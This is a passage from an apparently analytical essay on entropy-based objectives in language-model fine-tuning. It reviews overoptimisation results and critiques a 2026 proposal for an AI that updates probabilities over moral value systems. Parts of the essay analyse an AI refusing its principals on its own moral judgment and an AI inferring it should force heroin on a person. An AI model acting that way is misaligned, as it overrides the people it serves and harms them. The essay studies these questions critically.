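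Instruction tuning may be part of the cause. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models matched target distributions less well than the pretrained models they came from. The paper's training method beat the pretrained models in 10 of 21 comparisons, tied in 10 and lost in one. When a request specifies the probability of every outcome, as with the coin, an entropy rule adds nothing, and the only difficulty is getting the model to comply.

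### Replacing the reference model with entropy

Developers could avoid running a reference model by rewarding the fine-tuned model for high entropy. The best distribution is then proportional to exp(r(y)/τ), with no reference probability factor.

Plain entropy treats all texts with the same reward alike, and most possible texts are gibberish. Add a million strings of gibberish to the earlier example, each with a reward of 0, and suppose the reference model gives them a combined probability of one in a million. At τ = 1.32, the reference penalty roughly halves their combined probability. With plain entropy, each string is as probable as the response with reward 0, and together they get more than 99.999% of the probability. A reward model that scored gibberish low enough would prevent this, but it would have to do so for strings unlike any that people had rated.

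In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) tested the substitution on three Pythia language models learning to summarise text. They divided the entropy term by the length of the response, so that a model couldn't raise it just by writing more. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge the models' summaries against reference summaries. The main danger was overoptimisation, in which the reward model's scores go up while the summaries get worse.

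| Model size | Reference penalty, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy, lower learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Stable | Overoptimised | Stable at 10⁻⁷ |
| 2.8 billion | Stable | Overoptimised | Overoptimised at 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 6.9 billion | Stable | Overoptimised | Stable at 10⁻⁷ |

The run with the smallest model was stable, but the entropy term wasn't the reason, since the model did about as well when the term had a weight of zero. Çağatan and Akgün explain the difference by noting that the reference penalty grows and pulls a model back when it drifts, whereas the entropy term gives a response a larger reward as the response becomes less probable.

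To test this explanation, they penalised entropy instead of rewarding it. This prevented overoptimisation in the smallest model at the higher learning rate, but no setting they tried produced a stable improvement in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. They ran each setting only once and on one task, so the odd pattern across sizes could be chance.

The results don't rule out plain entropy when a model learns from a fixed set of comparisons. Çağatan and Akgün show that SimPO, a successful method of this kind, can be derived from the entropy objective by adding a length correction and a required margin between the preferred and rejected responses. They suggest that the fixed data and the margin partly make up for the lack of a reference model.

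### Beliefs and behaviour

The distributions in these methods are over what a driver does or what a model writes, not over hypotheses about what someone wants. The two kinds of distribution can differ even in a simple case.

Suppose the assistant is 80% sure that the reader wants the thorough version and not the brief one. Sending the version she wants earns a reward of 1 and sending the other earns 0, so the expected rewards are 0.8 for thorough and 0.2 for brief. If the reference model sends each version half the time, the penalised optimum sends the thorough one 65% of the time at τ = 1 and 99.8% of the time at τ = 0.1, even though the assistant's belief is 80% in both cases.

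This weakens Friedman and Shimony's objection that a probability which can only fall was too high to begin with. If three equally probable responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, fine-tuning can likewise only make the middle one rarer. But the rate at which a model gives a response isn't an estimate of anything, so it can't be too high in that sense. Developers who know this will happen have no reason to make the middle response rarer beforehand.

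The objection also applies when people use the distribution to make predictions. Ziebart and colleagues wanted to predict where drivers would go, so their distribution was also a belief about behaviour, and it has the same difficulty as Jaynes's prediction of the next toss. Language models can cause a similar confusion. Suppose a reference model answers "rain" with probability 0.7 and "dry" with probability 0.3, and these are good forecasts. If "dry" gets an extra reward of 1 because raters like it, then at τ = 1 its probability rises to 0.54, although nobody has learned anything about the weather.

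Representation dependence is a problem for behaviour too, as the forked road and gibberish examples show. A reference model removes it in the same way that a fixed prior does.

### Is fine-tuning Bayesian inference?

Korbak and colleagues argue that penalised fine-tuning approximates Bayesian inference, with the reference model P as the prior, exp(r/τ) as the evidence, and Q\* as the posterior. On this reading, using plain entropy amounts to assuming a uniform prior over all possible strings, which helps explain why dropping the reference model is risky.

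Bayesian inference needs an event to condition on, and Korbak and colleagues define one in an appendix. They assume that the reward r is never positive and let exp(r) be the probability that a text is "optimal". In their example, r is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive.

The construction works for the three responses. Subtracting 2 from every reward leaves Q\* unchanged and, at τ = 1.32, gives exp(r/τ) values of 0.22, 0.47 and 1. If the reference model writes responses and a judge accepts each kind with these probabilities, the accepted responses will be in the proportions 0.244, 0.312 and 0.444, the same as in the penalised optimum. Keeping only the accepted responses is conditioning in a space enlarged to include the judge's verdict.

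The inference in fine-tuning is about which text the model wrote, given that the judge accepted it. The prior is how often the reference model writes each text, not how likely the reader is to want it, and the reward function stays fixed. Any learning about people's preferences happened earlier, when the developers fitted the reward model to human comparisons.

Developers also choose the strength of the evidence by setting τ. If r is the log of a real acceptance probability, τ = 1 corresponds to approval by one judge and τ = 1/2 to approval by two independent judges. If r is only a score, no fact about judges determines τ. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view so far offers limited guidance on choosing such settings.

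A second round of training shows how the Bayesian and constraint readings differ. Suppose the developers make the fine-tuned model the new reference and train again with the same reward and τ = 1.32. The probabilities move to 0.083, 0.227 and 0.689, as if a second judge had approved. A Bayesian could justify this second shift only if there were a second verdict. If the developers had instead required an average reward of 1.2, the model would already meet the constraint and wouldn't change.

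## A 2026 proposal to update over value systems by maximum entropy

A recent proposal uses minimum relative entropy to address which moral values an AI should act on, a broader question than what one reader wants. *Do We Want Obedience or Alignment?* (Millidge, 2025) describes two options. An AI can obey the people in charge of it, which risks concentrating power in a few hands, or it can follow ethical principles, which someone has to choose. The proposal, called maximum entropy morality, appeared in a sequel in August 2026 and tries to avoid choosing those principles once and for all. The AI assigns probabilities to many value systems and revises those probabilities as moral evidence arrives.

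*Preference Aggregation as Bayesian Inference* (2023), an earlier post on the same blog, argued that combining many people's preferences is essentially the same mathematical problem as Bayesian inference. The newer essay adds evidence that comes as constraints.

### What the AI would revise, and what it would protect

Each hypothesis is a value system, which in the simplest version is a utility function that assigns a number to every possible state of the world. The author concedes that a real AI could not list such functions, and expects that it would have only a rough sense of its moral uncertainty. The author would also rather judge whole histories than end states, because two routes to the same outcome can involve very different amounts of suffering.

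The AI's current distribution is the prior for each update. The author thinks the initial distribution should be very spread out, except for a few convictions that people are sure of.

Moral data include expressed preferences, expressions of suffering, thought experiments, historical changes in ethics and scientific studies of consciousness. The author takes no position on whether moral facts exist. Some data would favour one value system over another in the ordinary Bayesian way, and others would constrain the whole distribution over value systems.

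The AI would also protect the conditions that people need to go on revising their values:

- People can reverse earlier decisions, and nobody closes off options without very good reason.
- Records show how and why values changed, in terms that people today could follow.
- No single agent decides everything or can punish others outside agreed legal channels.
- Individuals and groups have room to pursue values that look mistaken.
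- Everyone who counts morally today keeps basic rights, such as protection from killing and torture.
- People continue to do their own moral thinking, and AIs do not steer it.

The essay calls these protections constraints too, but they could limit either the AI's behaviour or its prior. Suppose some value system rejects the basic rights. If the rights limit behaviour, the AI can give that system a 1% chance of being correct and still refuse to act on it. If they limit the prior, the system starts with probability zero, and minimising relative entropy can never raise that probability. The essay compares such rules to regions of zero prior probability, but also warns against ruling out moral possibilities before the evidence does. Limiting only behaviour fits that warning better.

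### The reasons for the rule

The main reason is caution. A designer who builds in one value system gives it probability 1, and no later evidence can change that. The author wants the AI to keep any uncertainty that the evidence has not removed. On this account, entropy has no moral value of its own and is only used to choose the update.

Under the proposal, people do the reflecting themselves, and their uncertainty may never disappear. This differs from coherent extrapolated volition, an older idea in which an AI would work out what humanity would want after long reflection and then pursue it.

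The author also argues that maximum entropy includes Bayesian inference and extends it to constraints. Caticha and Giffin support the first point by deriving Bayes's rule as a special case. But their derivation starts from a joint prior over hypotheses and data, which already contains the probability of each piece of data under each hypothesis. An AI that doesn't know how probable a moral argument would be under each value system can't get those probabilities from the entropy rule.

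### Three value systems and one constraint

The essay has no worked example, but a small one can illustrate the rule. Suppose a doctor asks an AI to write a falsely hopeful letter to a dying patient, and the patient's family supports the request. The AI considers three value systems: "comfort" (prior probability 0.5), which permits a lie that spares suffering; "family" (0.3), which permits a lie that the family wants; and "honesty" (0.2), which forbids both.

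A patients' group then argues against such letters. In response, the AI adopts the constraint that the value systems permitting the letter have a total probability of at most 0.2.

Those systems start with a total of 0.8. Relative entropy grows as the total moves away from 0.8, so the rule lowers it to exactly 0.2 and no further. The rule keeps the 5 to 3 ratio between comfort and family because the constraint doesn't restrict it.

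| | Comfort | Family | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Minimum relative entropy | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Maximum entropy, ignoring the prior | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
| Conditioning, relative probabilities 1, 1, 16 | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Conditioning, relative probabilities 2, 5, 50 | 0.080 | 0.120 | 0.800 |
| Conditioning, relative probabilities 1, 1, 4 | 0.313 | 0.188 | 0.500 |

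In the last three rows, the AI conditions on having received this argument. Each row lists the relative probability of receiving it under comfort, family and honesty. Conditioning matches the entropy rule if the argument was 16 times as probable under honesty as under either of the others, which would make it very strong evidence. If it was only 4 times as probable, the value systems that support the letter should keep half the probability.

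In the fifth row, the argument is stronger evidence against comfort than against family, perhaps because much of it is about how patients feel when they are deceived. The result satisfies the same constraint, but family now ranks above comfort. The entropy rule can't account for this difference because the constraint applies only to the total of the two.

The argument might also have been about facts rather than values. Suppose the patients' group showed that patients nearly always discover the lie and suffer more as a result. Comfort would then forbid the letter, and the total for systems that permit it would drop from 0.8 to 0.3 before any value system lost support. Lowering that total to 0.2 would leave comfort at 0.571, family at 0.2 and honesty at 0.229. An AI that missed the change would cut comfort to 0.125 because it was mistaken about medicine.

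### From an argument to a number

The patients' argument does not contain the number 0.2, and moral arguments in general don't supply numbers. Jaynes's die problem needed a constraint rule to turn past tosses into an expected value, but the tosses did supply an average.

The proposal includes independent validators, who would check where moral data came from, and a log that would let people undo a mistaken update. These are sensible defences against forged or selectively chosen evidence, but they don't determine whether a genuine argument should set the limit at 0.2 or 0.5. In the example, how probable honesty becomes depends on that choice. A joking footnote in the proposal refers to the power of whoever decides the constraint.

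The AI could calculate the limit by conditioning on the argument, but it would then already have the full posterior and would not need the entropy rule. If it instead accepts a limit from a panel of people, it should consider how the panel chooses what to report. If the panel only sends upper limits on the systems that permit lying, the AI can predict that the probability of those systems will never rise, which makes the updating deceptive in Gaifman and Vasudevan's sense.

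Armstrong identified a more general version of this problem in *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* (2020). In his view, a prior over preferences is of little use by itself because nearly all the difficulty lies in updating it. An AI cannot observe preferences as plain facts about the world, so it needs bridging assumptions that connect what people do to what they want.

A follow-up, *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, gives the example of someone who orders Sichuan hot pot, praises it, recommends it to friends and comes back for more. This is good evidence that the diner likes hot pot, but much weaker evidence if the restaurant belongs to a mobster the diner owes money to. The evidence is also weaker, for a different reason, if the owner is the diner's child.

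A false bridging assumption can do serious harm. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an AI and a person work together to maximise a reward function that only the person knows. Suppose the person would refuse heroin if asked beforehand, but would ask for more after being forced to take it. An AI that assumes people know their own reward functions has to find one that explains both answers. Armstrong shows that one such function makes it best to force the heroin on the person first. Bayesian updating makes this worse, because the AI has to explain the second answer as soon as it can predict it, even if nobody takes the drug.

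A more accurate assumption would be that people have an imperfect idea of what they want and make biased choices. Armstrong accepts this but finds it far too vague to compute with. A usable version would be a joint prior over people's reward functions and the ways they behave, and writing that down would mean solving most of the original problem.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied that an AI that plays such a cooperative game optimally has no reason to rig its learning. But he agreed that a bad prior or update rule could still make it behave badly, and that assuming people are rational would probably be unsafe. The remaining disagreement was therefore only about rigging, and bridging assumptions were still needed.

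The difficulty is greater for moral data, because the value systems disagree about the bridge from the data to a moral conclusion. Suppose the patient reads the hopeful letter and dies content. That contentment is evidence in favour of the letter under comfort, but it shows nothing under honesty, because it comes from a lie. So the AI can't first settle what the data show and then use them to choose between the two systems.

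Inferring values from expressed preferences requires a second assumption. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes both that behaviour roughly maximises expected utility and that preferences adequately represent values. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) adds that people construct their preferences partly through interaction with adaptive technology, as the dress shopper did with GPT-5.2.

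Some influence of this kind seems acceptable. Armstrong imagines an AI persuading someone who dislikes strawberries to try them a few times, until strawberries become a favourite food. To allow this while forbidding the heroin, the AI needs an assumption that separates arguing from forcing, and a very capable AI might find the two almost equally easy. The 2026 proposal forbids manipulation, but its author acknowledges that there is no clear line between helpful and harmful persuasion and offers no specific way to draw one.

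### Where constraints have an advantage

The case for the proposal is strongest when likelihoods are hardest to find. A thought experiment can be equally clear, and its conclusion can follow equally well, whichever value system is correct, so it is hard to give any meaning to "the probability of this argument if honesty is right". A panel might still judge, after careful thought, that the systems permitting the letter deserve a probability of no more than 0.2. The entropy rule lets an AI use that judgement without inventing three likelihoods. The author still expects some moral theories to predict moral data well or badly, so constraints would supplement ordinary evidence.

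Repetition also affects the entropy rule differently from conditioning. Suppose ten philosophers argue against the letter, and the AI treats each argument as independent and 4 times as probable under honesty. Conditioning on all ten leaves comfort and family with a combined probability of about 4 in a million. If the ten philosophers all studied with the same teacher, that figure is far too low. Under the entropy rule, a limit of 0.2 has the same effect however many times the AI hears it, and the probability of family stays at 0.075.

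This protects minority views from being outweighed by many related arguments. But if the ten arguments were independent, the AI would be wrong to ignore nine of them. A Bayesian who knew about the shared teacher could build it into the likelihoods and get both cases right. The method therefore has an advantage when the AI doesn't know how its sources are related, which may often be the case.

### What the proposal leaves open

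Someone has to choose the value systems and their prior probabilities. The essay notes that near-identical theories could distort the result, as near-copies did in reward learning, and favors discounting theories by their similarity. But it doesn't supply a measure of similarity or specify whose moral opinions the prior should represent. The choice of whose opinions to use matters in the example, because the ratio between comfort and family comes entirely from the prior.

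The AI also needs to know how long a constraint lasts. Suppose hospice nurses persuade the panel that comfort deserves a probability of at least 0.2. The AI now has an upper limit and a lower limit, and it can process them in three ways:

| | Comfort | Family | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit first, then upper | 0.200 or more at first, then 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Upper limit first, then lower | 0.200 | 0.069 | 0.731 |
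| Both together | 0.200 | 0 | 0.800 |

*Updating Probabilities with Data and Moments* bases the choice on whether the first constraint still holds when the second arrives. The 2026 essay gives no way to tell whether a moral constraint still holds.

Processing both limits together permanently eliminates the family system. This adds little to the relative entropy from the original prior, which is 0.926 with both limits and 0.832 with the upper limit alone. Elsewhere the author recommends judging the size of an update by how reversible it is and how many options it leaves open. By that standard the elimination is a very large update, so the two ideas of a minimal update can conflict.

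Once the AI has settled on a distribution over value systems, it still needs a way to decide whether to write the letter. The proposal starts with expected value, putting the value systems on a common scale. Suppose comfort has probability 0.125, family 0.075 and honesty 0.8. If the letter is worth 1 under comfort and family and −1 under honesty, its expected value is −0.6 and the AI should refuse. If the letter is only a minor wrong under honesty, worth −0.1, its expected value is 0.12 and the AI should write it. The proposal also considers steeper penalties for harm and a limited number of vetoes. If a veto could be used for honesty here, the AI would refuse in both cases.

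Maximising expected value can also conflict with the aim of letting value systems flourish in proportion to their support. In a hospital with ten wards, proportional support might allow hopeful letters in two, but maximising expected value would allow them in none, because each letter has an expected value of −0.6.

Finally, the probabilities concern what is right, which may differ from what anyone wants. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, a post from December 2025, argues that an AI uncertain about the nature of values can't be completely aligned with human values or intent, because it must take seriously the possibility that it should serve an objective morality instead. The 2026 proposal partly accepts this incomplete alignment, since its AI may refuse even powerful people. But the AI could be 95% sure that the doctor wants the letter and 80% sure that writing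 it would be wrong. It would then need a rule for weighing the first probability against the second.
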